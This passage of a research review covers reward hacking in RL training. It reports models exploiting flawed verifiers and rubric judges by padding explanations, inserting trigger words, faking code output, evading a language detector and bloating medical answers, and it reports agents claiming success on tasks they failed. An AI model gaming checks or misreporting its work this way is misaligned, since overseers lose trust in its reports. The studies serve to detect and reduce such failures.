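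Under the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations by citing more features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations became shorter over the same period, so a check on length would have missed the padding. In the first run, the proxy score ended at 0.940 while the target fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In the second, the target fell to 0.639. These falls are about 2.4 and 3.3 times their standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The recall-only verifier also encouraged padding.

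Under the outcome-only verifier, training almost stopped. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all eight explanations in a group got the same score and none scored above average. The proxy score was perfect, while the target ended at 0.714, statistically indistinguishable from its starting value.

Random reading errors weakened training. At 5% noise the target still rose to 0.821, but at 15% and 30% it ended below its starting value. In these runs the proxy understated the quality of the explanations.

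The remaining verifiers did little or no harm because they mostly ranked explanations correctly. The outdated policy produced training scores of 0.619 and 0.458 in runs whose target scores ended at 0.875 and 0.840. Lowering every score in a group equally doesn't change which explanations the trainer reinforces. The researchers had informally expected the AI judge to cause trouble, since it initially gave explanations an average score of 0.884 when their average target score was 0.731. But its selection error was low, and in the only run trained against it, the target score ended at 0.865, close to the control average.

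They summarised the harm in a formula, where harm is the control's average final target score minus that of the run:

harm ≈ c × selection error × share of steps with a usable signal

The constant c was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.207, and the measured harm was 0.204. For the outcome-only run, it gives 0.071, less than half the measured 0.158. The researchers fitted the constants after these runs, so the close agreement on sufficiency is not a successful prediction. The share of usable steps also has to be measured during training, or at least during a short pilot.

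Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that overrating does more damage than underrating, because a model can learn to produce whatever the verifier overrates, while underrating mostly wastes good examples. The evidence for this is weaker in the table than in the constants. The sufficiency verifier and the 15% noise verifier had similar selection errors (0.209 and 0.192) and did similar harm (0.204 and 0.232 for sufficiency, 0.193 and 0.223 for noise). The constants differ so much because the harm in the sufficiency runs occurred over about 60% as many usable steps as in the noise runs.

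### What failed to replicate

The researchers repeated the experiment with different training software, two base models and several other changes. Training on the sufficiency verifier lowered the target relative to the control in all ten new runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Padding, stalled training and harmless verifiers appeared again.

The sufficiency verifier did less harm in the new runs, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The team registered several possible explanations in advance, including the number of trainable weights, their numerical precision and the amount of training, but none accounted for the difference. The constants in the formula fell to 0.565 and 0.175. Their ratio rose from 2.3 to 3.2, but its 95% interval was 1.0 to 10.5, so the new runs provide little evidence about how much worse overrating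 is.

The results partly support the explanation that a weak model may fail to exploit a flaw that a better one can. A base model with a starting target score of 0.672 lost only 0.017 when trained with the sufficiency verifier, but it lost 0.087 after further preparation had raised its starting score to 0.764. The target score can also fall when training stalls. One outcome-only run lost 0.094, as much as a comparable sufficiency run, while its proxy score stayed near its maximum.

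An audit of this kind can therefore identify a verifier that is likely to cause harm, but it can't yet estimate how much.

### Whether noisy verifiers are tolerable

Most verifiers make mistakes, and studies published in 2026 seem to disagree about whether this matters. Separating random errors from systematic ones resolves much of the disagreement. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, so a model can't learn to trigger one. A systematic error depends on some other property of the output, such as a word or a format, which a model can learn to produce or avoid.

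Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied mainly random errors. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short Python problems, using unit tests as the verifier. In their main experiment they inverted all the test results for a group of programs with probability p, drawing afresh each time the problem came up. Inverting a whole group reverses the direction of the training update, so the average update is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, times the noise-free one. With 20% noise, 60% of the signal remains; with 30%, 40%; and with 50%, none. (Limits on the size of each update make the real relation less exact.)

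The average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free 89.0% for noise up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. It fell substantially at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could exceed 1 point. Arunkumar and colleagues cite the study as finding 15% noise benign, but its current version sets no general threshold and does not claim robustness to persistent errors.

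Even for random noise, percentages from different experiments are not always comparable, because they can apply to different units. When Plesner and colleagues inverted 10% of individual test results, final scores fell to 85.2%, compared with 88.3% when they inverted 10% of whole groups and 88.4% without noise. In the access-policy experiment, a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features means that about 80% of explanations contain at least one error (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). The effect of noise also depends on the training method. With an earlier trainer that did not cap the size of its updates, the target fell to 0.083 under the same 15% noise, although that figure comes from only eight test contexts.

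*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors. The models added and subtracted decimal numbers, so a program could check every answer exactly. Moderate random noise slowed training but hardly changed the final result. Systematically rejecting certain correct answers usually had the same effect, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer written in English. In that case, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector fail.

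Systematic false passes did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", the model began writing code-like text and inventing its output, and its accuracy collapsed almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to how well outputs containing the accepted word score on the target relative to other answers to the same question. Rewarding a common habit leads to collapse if the habit accompanies bad answers and to a plateau if it accompanies good ones. Rare habits that accompany bad answers tended to die out.

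The initial rate of false passes did not predict these outcomes. In another experiment, the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one, and training plateaued. Accepting near misses only above or only below the correct answer produced fewer false passes at the start but worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Using the exact verifier at one step in ten mostly fixed the runs that had plateaued, but the run that collapsed required it at every second step.

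Arunkumar and colleagues report that in 2026 Mitsuhashi and colleagues injected random errors into training on school mathematics problems and found false fails more damaging than false passes. This is compatible with the arithmetic experiments, which seem to point the other way, because a model can't seek out random false passes. False fails can also waste scarce successes, because if a verifier wrongly rejects the only right answer in a group, every answer scores zero and the group contributes nothing to training. *TinyV* (2025) studied this loss in mathematical training by comparing a verifier's verdicts with those of an AI model, and argues that reducing false fails improves the result.

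*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested false passes that occur naturally in a widely used set of Python problems, rather than errors injected on purpose. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps with either the original tests, about three per problem, or a separate set of about 105 per problem. Zhang then scored both groups on new problems using the larger set. In the main comparison, models trained with the larger set did only 0.20 percentage points better. The 95% upper bound on that advantage was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but there was no measurable corresponding difference in performance on new problems.

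Before training the model, Zhang also audited the tests by sampling 16 programs per problem from it and counting false passes, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Problems with more false passes in this audit also had more during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. However, the share of false passes did not grow as training continued.

A likely reason is that the mistakes were specific to each problem. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so learning one would not help with the next, whereas the word "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic question. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still find a flaw that many problems share. The extra tests were also an imperfect reference measure. Zhang reviewed the 2,821 false passes that had earned a reward in the main experiment and confirmed only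 about 48% as wrong.

### Whether a synthetic target behaves like a human one

The main objection to all these experiments is that their targets are reward models or access policies rather than human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the gold model and the proxies shared an architecture, and the gold model's preferences were always consistent. Those preferences may have been unusually easy for the proxies to learn, in which case the experiment would understate how soon a proxy trained on human labels diverges from its target. The gold model can also be wrong about what people would prefer. If optimisation finds answers that both models score highly but a person would not, the gold score keeps rising after human approval has begun to fall.

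Aouad and colleagues reduce the first worry but not the second. Their gold model and proxies came from different model families, and the relation between data and peak score held when they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. But that noise was random and strongest where two answers had similar gold scores, so it doesn't reproduce biases that people share, such as a liking for confident answers. The study also didn't test human preferences, and it selected among existing answers instead of training a model.

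The access-policy experiment avoids the risk that a trained model will exploit a gold model's errors, because a program computes the relevant features exactly. However, the researchers still chose the target formula, and another program has to identify which features an explanation cites. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad its explanations had the highest average harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.779, against 0.740 and 0.745 for the two models trained on the exact target. The differences were within the margin of error. The padding model cited nearly every feature, which people are unlikely to want from an explanation, but the formula did not penalise this.

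The objection therefore applies much more strongly to the numbers than to the mechanisms. A controlled experiment can prove that a proxy with a particular flaw can lower a target, and a control run can show that the flaw was responsible. But the coefficients and stopping points are specific to the models and target used. The harm from the sufficiency verifier changed at least twofold when the researchers changed the software and kept the same target, so there is little reason to expect such figures to hold when human judgement replaces a computed target. A developer who needs a stopping point for a system trained on human ratings would have to collect new human judgements at several levels of optimisation, which is the expense the synthetic design was meant to avoid.

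## Rubrics and AI judges compared with stronger judges

Researchers who study open-ended tasks such as medical advice often use a stronger AI model as the reference measure, because repeated human judgements are expensive. They train a language model against a cheap AI judge (an AI model that grades answers) and periodically have a stronger judge grade its answers. The stronger judge is usually too expensive to supply the training reward. The design resembles the gold-model experiments but uses judges and rubrics closer to those used in practice. It has no exactly computed target, so the accuracy of its results is limited by the accuracy of the stronger judge.

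### How a rubric becomes a score

For each criterion in a rubric, the judge decides whether it holds for the answer. Let w be the criterion's weight, and let g be 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the AI data company Scale AI, combine these decisions as follows:

score = [sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria] / sum of |w| over all criteria

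An answer earns credit for meeting the positive criteria and for avoiding the negative ones. Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain has three criteria: advising urgent care (weight 5), naming at least two warning signs (weight 2) and giving a wrong dose of aspirin (weight −3). If an answer advises urgent care, names one warning sign and doesn't mention a dose, its score is (5 + 0 + 3)/10, or 0.8.

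If the judge wrongly counts the single warning sign as two, the score rises to 1. Another answer might meet both positive criteria and give no wrong dose, but falsely claim that pain which fades can't come from the heart. Even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly would give this answer a 1, because no criterion covers the false claim. A better judge would fix the miscount but not the missing criterion, so a study needs to separate these two faults to show whether improving the judge or the rubric would help.

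The scale also depends on the formula. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides by the total positive points available. A blank answer to the chest pain question would score 0 on this scale. It would score 0.3 on the other scale because it avoids giving a wrong dose.

### Holding the rubric fixed and changing the judge

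Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In each domain, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, using the same training settings. A panel of three AI models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore came from how they applied the rubric.

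Under the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and ended at 0.360.

To estimate how much of the new credit was undeserved, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They took the criteria that the training judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one, and calculated the exploitation rate:

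exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 13 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
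| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise without the judge making more mistakes, because it also rises when genuine gains shrink. If 8 of 20 newly credited points are undeserved, the rate is 40%. If genuine gains later fall from 12 points to 4 while undeserved credit stays at 8, the rate becomes 67%. In the weak-judge runs, however, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, so undeserved credit was accumulating. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise in the medical domain, so it is unlikely that only small models exploit a weak judge.

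HealthBench served as a check, with different questions, rubrics and grader (GPT-4.1). The model trained against the weak medical judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. These figures imply that it lost about 20% of its gain, although the paper puts the loss at 25%. The model trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

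*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a second Scale AI study, found a larger decline. The researchers trained a newer model with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold judge. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while the gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the gold judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

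Yang and colleagues also tracked the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the gold judge rejects. They did not treat the size of the gap between the judges' scores as evidence of exploitation, because a gold judge that is stricter by a constant amount would produce a gap even without exploitation. But a constant difference cannot make one score fall while the other rises. The gold judge's errors could still change as the answers change, so the researchers also examined the answers and found that they had become more like templates.

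Their remedy was to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut earned a reward every time. With about half the criteria removed, the gold score on science questions averaged 57.4% late in training, compared with 50.4% without the change. The score still fell well below its peak, and stopping the ordinary run at its peak of 67.5% would have worked better, if the developer knew where that peak was.

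Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) isolated particular biases in a judge, which neither of the previous two studies does. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they added a known bias to a rubric judge and recorded the score with and without it. When they gave a bonus for self-praise, a model trained on medical conversations fell from a HealthBench score of 42.8 to 36.1. Without the bonus, it rose to 47.4. In two of their eight combinations of bias and task, the model never learned to exploit the bias.

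### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel had rejected. They used AI models to describe and classify the errors, which fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as with the single warning sign above.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer did not state, often by inferring it from the context. For example, an answer might recommend a treatment without giving the reason that the criterion required.
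- In 29.4%, the answer mentioned the right topic or a related idea but did not make the specific claim.

The judges made the first kind of error even though their instructions told them to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, except where the criterion merely listed examples. Splitting compound criteria might help, but the study did not test this.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that rubrics are generally difficult to apply, rather than that one model has blind spots. GPT-5.4 described the errors and was also part of the panel, so the classification may share the panel's mistakes.

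### Judging with and without the rubric

To find out what the rubrics left out, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the version trained against the strong medical judge. The three panel models judged pairs of answers to 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

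The judges working without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Inclusion criteria, such as naming three symptoms or advising the reader to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

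For a given question, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria also tended to contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met, so the errors seem to have increased mainly because the answers made more claims. These are correlations, and to establish the cause, researchers would need to train the same model on rubrics with different weights.

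The judges in the second comparison had general instructions but no question-specific rubric. Their prompt listed the qualities in the table and included instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Different instructions might have weakened the judges' preference for the original model. The comparison also had no human readers. Still, all three panel models rated completeness as improved and factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality as worse.

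On HealthBench questions, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 in the table. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoidance. That could explain why the two kinds of judging agreed more often, but not why the ratings without a rubric fell less, because those judges weren't given HealthBench's rubrics and the model wasn't trained on them. The questions may have encouraged less padding, since answers became 1.7 times as long, rather than nearly 3 times.

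The overall rating without a rubric fell in all four runs, but it fell less with the stronger training judge. The drop was 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, and 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one.

The definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* requires a final result worse than the starting point. Whether the medical run meets it depends on the reference measure, because the trained model beats the original when the panel applies the rubric but loses when the panel does not.

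### A warning sign that needs no panel

Checking every criterion with three advanced models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalisation gap, which they calculate from the trained model's own probabilities. They show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to each question. Then they calculate the probability that the same model gives to those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

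gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

A token is a word or part of a word. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model's writing gets closer to what it would write if it could see the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel's peak. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving in the middle of training, while the training score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. The benefit was modest in these experiments. Across three model sizes in the medical domain, using the training score to decide when to stop lowered the panel's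 score by 0.45% to 1.81% from its peak, compared with at most 0.13% when using the gap.

The measure works only if the model writes good answers when it can see the rubric. On medical questions, the panel gave the original model's answers 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score from training against the weak judge. Scores for answers written with the rubric stayed high throughout training, so the gap's shrinking was not caused by worse comparison answers.

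The gap does not show which criteria the judge wrongly credited, and it cannot show what the rubric omits. Under the strong medical judge, the gap kept shrinking until the last checkpoint, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

### How closely AI judges match human experts

The panel is made up of AI models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared its judgements with those of medical and science experts on 200 prompts and about 6,400 individual judgements. They used macro-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated separately for passes and fails and then averaged. On a scale of 0 to 100, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5.

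By this measure, the panel was no closer to the experts than the strong training judge was. Requiring all three models to agree didn't help much, with scores of 80.5 and 80.3. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because the panel had to be unanimous, but a unanimous panel can still reject an answer that an expert would accept. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo rather than from models trained against a judge, so the check doesn't show how well the panel grades answers from such models.

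Human experts disagree with one another too. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, two experts and several AI judges graded answers to 101 tasks. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.603 between the AI judge the researchers chose and the experts, and 0.589 between the two experts. An AI judge can therefore agree with an expert about as well as another expert does and still disagree on many criteria.

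Studies in law and medicine have found similar levels of agreement. *LexRubric* (2026) compared an AI judge with three legal experts and found 79.4% agreement on individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. Kappa is much lower than the raw percentage because about half of the judgements would have matched by chance. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), an AI judge gave exactly the same rating as individual experts 80.1% of the time, averaged over three experts (6,075 pairs of ratings). Those ratings covered only 12 deliberately selected cases.

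*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95.4% agreement on 3,864 rubric items. The human graders were eight trained annotators, and all the answers came from one model, so the result is weak evidence about other models or specialists' judgements.

Agreement was lower on overall preferences. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 samples, and the majority vote of three AI judges matched the experts' majority vote 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. On individual rubric items, the AI judges were stricter than the experts. They confirmed 89% to 98% of the violations that experts found but rejected some items that experts accepted. If Mahmoud's panel is similarly strict, the exploitation rate includes some credit that experts would have thought was deserved.

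*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 13 studies, found correlations between AI and expert scores from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The lowest correlations were mostly for open-ended counselling and clinical text assessed on several qualities. Scores can also correlate highly without matching. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison in which the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion.

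In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), researchers rewrote the rubric clauses on which AI judges disagreed. The judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. A study that relies on a panel of AI judges therefore still needs some expert grades, which researchers can also use to correct for the judges' errors.

### Real task outcomes as the reference

When AI agents use tools to carry out tasks, researchers can sometimes replace the stronger judge with a record of what happened. For example, if an agent claims to have booked a flight, a program can check whether the booking is in the database. A false pass is a run that the judge passed but that actually failed.

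Agents often claim success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the recorded state of simulated personal apps. Agents designed to explicitly report when they have finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. AI judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to reduce this error by improving the rubric. Their program started from a general rubric and showed an AI model the runs that the judge had misjudged, along with the true outcomes. The model rewrote the rubric, and the program kept revisions that did at least as well on a separate set of runs. In one case, an agent told the customer that a booking had succeeded, although the booking tool had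 returned an error because the payment did not add up. The judge passed this run when using the general rubric but failed it when using the revised one.

The final test used 62 customer-service runs, of which 52 had failed. The judge passed 9 of the failures with the general rubric and 6 with the revised one. Quinn and colleagues call this roughly half as many, but it is a third fewer. The verdicts differed on only three runs. All three favoured the revised rubric, but if each were equally likely to favour either rubric, all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time. On a shopping benchmark, the judge passed 23 of 47 failures with the general rubric and 22 with the revised one.

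The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, was also poor at the task. It recognised only 2 of the 10 successful runs with either rubric, and it was less accurate overall than a rule that marked every run as a failure. The study shows how to measure over-crediting against real outcomes, but it provides little evidence that the revised rubrics reduce it.

Counting how many failures a judge catches can also mislead, because a judge that marks most runs as failures will catch many by accident. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) changed one step in correct runs of a simulated support desk and compared the judge's verdicts on the faulty and original versions. Some faults left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It saw the same text for the original runs and so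 flagged them just as often, which means it had not detected the faults.

Mohammadi recommends taking the share of faulty runs that the judge flags and subtracting the share of original runs that it flags. The difference was zero for the judge that saw only the reply, 0.69 for a judge that saw every step but had to assess only the reply, and 1.00 when it had to check each step. Some apparent judge errors therefore come from what researchers show the judge and what they ask it to do.

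### Testing the rubric itself

Comparing judges cannot reveal a missing criterion when all of them use the same rubric. Software engineers check a test suite by adding faults to a program and seeing whether the tests catch them, and *Mubric* (2026) applies the same idea to rubrics. It starts with a good reference answer, creates versions with known defects and checks that each defect is real. If the rubric takes off too few points for a defect, an AI model revises it. The revised rubric replaces the original only if it penalises the planted defects better in a new test. The method can reveal only gaps that involve the kinds of defect its designers planted, and it could make a rubric take more points off good answers that differ from the reference.

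Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, planted faults in the rubrics instead of the answers. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts and used AI to create 720 damaged versions, for example by deleting criteria, duplicating them, merging them or making them vague. They calculated 17 measures of each rubric's content. A simple statistical classifier used the changes in these measures to identify which of eight kinds of fault had been planted, with 75.0% accuracy. An AI model that read the rubrics was right 56.7% of the time, but the comparison favoured the classifier, because the classifier had information about the undamaged version of each rubric, while the AI model saw one version at a time and also had to recognise rubrics with no planted fault.

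The same study tested whether the most important criteria carry the most weight. Five simulated experts, all versions of an AI model with different professional profiles, voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of the 48 original rubrics where a comparison was possible, less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. On average, an answer could fail one essential criterion and still keep as much as 95% of the score. Real experts might vote differently, so the weights in those 10 rubrics are worth checking, but the votes don't establish that they are wrong.

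Measures of rubric quality are also proxies. When Aich and colleagues merged several criteria into one, a measure of average relevance rose because each merged criterion covered more of the task. A program that used this measure to improve rubrics would therefore tend to produce compound criteria, and judges often give credit for these when an answer meets only part of them.

Comparing different solutions to the same task can also reveal defects in a rubric. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, gives an invented example in which a user asks for a column of totals in one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric requires a column labelled "Total", correct sums and no changes to other sheets. One solution uses formulas, another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values, and a third uses formulas but also changes the style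 of a heading on another sheet.

The first two solutions get the same score, even though only the one that uses formulas will update when the data change, so the rubric is missing a criterion. The third solution's score depends on whether the judge considers a new heading style a change to the sheet, so that criterion is ambiguous. Neither problem is obvious until someone applies the rubric to solutions that differ in these ways.

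Hasanbeig and colleagues tested their method on 259 spreadsheet tasks, using workbooks produced by three AI models. With their rubrics, the judge passed 29.5% of 312 wrong workbooks, compared with 42.6% with rubrics that an AI model wrote from the task description and the original workbook. However, their system was also given the differences between the reference solution and the original workbook. When it had only one attempted solution to learn from, its rubrics did about as well before the repair step as after it, so the improvement came from how it first wrote the rubrics.

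Comparing solutions from three models led to repairs on 20 tasks where a single attempt had revealed no problem. AI reviewers audited 19 of these repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. They also found that the benchmark's reference workbook was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks, so some apparent false passes were correct. One of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. Comparing solutions can reveal a missing criterion only when the solutions differ on it.

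## Automated tests compared with expert review and stricter tests

For software, researchers can use better reference measures than a second AI judge. They can ask a program's maintainers whether they would accept a patch, or run stricter tests on the patch. Most studies that do this use SWE-bench, the collection of problems from Python projects that included the SymPy bug.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

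According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each SWE-bench problem comes with two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes after a correct fix. The other contains regression tests, which pass before and after the fix and detect damage to other features. An AI agent sees the issue report and the original code but not the tests. Its patch counts as a solution only if every test passes.

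Builders of such collections check that the developers' own fix, the reference patch, passes the tests and that the original code fails them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this proves that some patch can pass, but not that every correct patch will pass or that every wrong one will fail.

In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems to try to remove unfair ones. The 500 it kept form SWE-bench Verified.

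### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass

In METR's study of maintainers' reviews, published in March 2026, four maintainers judged patches as if deciding whether to accept them. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one maintains Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one maintains pytest, a testing tool. The patches addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. AI agents running five models from mid-2024 to September 2025 wrote 296 of the patches. Human developers wrote the other 47, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. METR did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

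The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, but they couldn't run the projects' automated checks. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them less suspicious of functional faults. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because the agents hadn't been told to write any. In the main analysis, maintainers reviewed only AI patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejections.

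The maintainers approved 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as the highest approval rate that patches could realistically get and divided each model's rate by it, so a model with 34% approval received an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the automated scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, they were 34.9 points higher.

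These two differences imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers approved about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers would therefore have approved about 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human patches.

### Whether the adjustment is fair

Dividing by 68% means counting every rejection of a human patch as a mistake, because the project had accepted those patches. It also means assuming that maintainers wrongly reject acceptable AI patches at the same rate and never approve unacceptable ones.

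If maintainers approve 10% of unacceptable patches, an approval rate of 39% would mean that 51% of the passing AI patches are acceptable, instead of 58%, and the adjusted gap would grow from 24 points to about 28. But if maintainers recognised the style of AI-written code and approved only half of the acceptable AI patches, the gap would shrink to about 12 points. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised some patches, including human ones that were already part of their projects. Maintainers may also have rejected some human patches because standards had changed since the projects accepted them.

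The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its margin of error. Over that range, the adjusted gap would be between about 16 and 29 points. The rate for human patches would have to be as low as 39% to eliminate the gap, so the adjustment mostly affects the gap's size.

The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable. Human patches averaged 90%, and about 85% of them were rated at 80% or more, so many of the rejected ones were nearly acceptable. When METR applied this 80% threshold to AI patches, the automated scores were still 23.8 points higher before any adjustment.

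### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the problem properly. Claude Opus 4's approval rate was little higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many problems its patches now passed the tests and were faulted only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The 24-point gap therefore includes both patches that do not work and patches that work but need tidying, and it would be smaller if the target were only to fix the fault.

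### Weak evidence of a trend

METR also asked whether the gap was growing. The table gives its estimates, with standard errors in brackets. All rows except the second use the 68% adjustment.

| Comparison | Automated score minus approval, in points | Extra growth in the automated score, in points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
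| Only models that led at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but the trend reverses for scikit-learn. The trend is also much smaller and less certain without GPT-5, which was not the leading model when it was released. METR calls the trend only suggestive.

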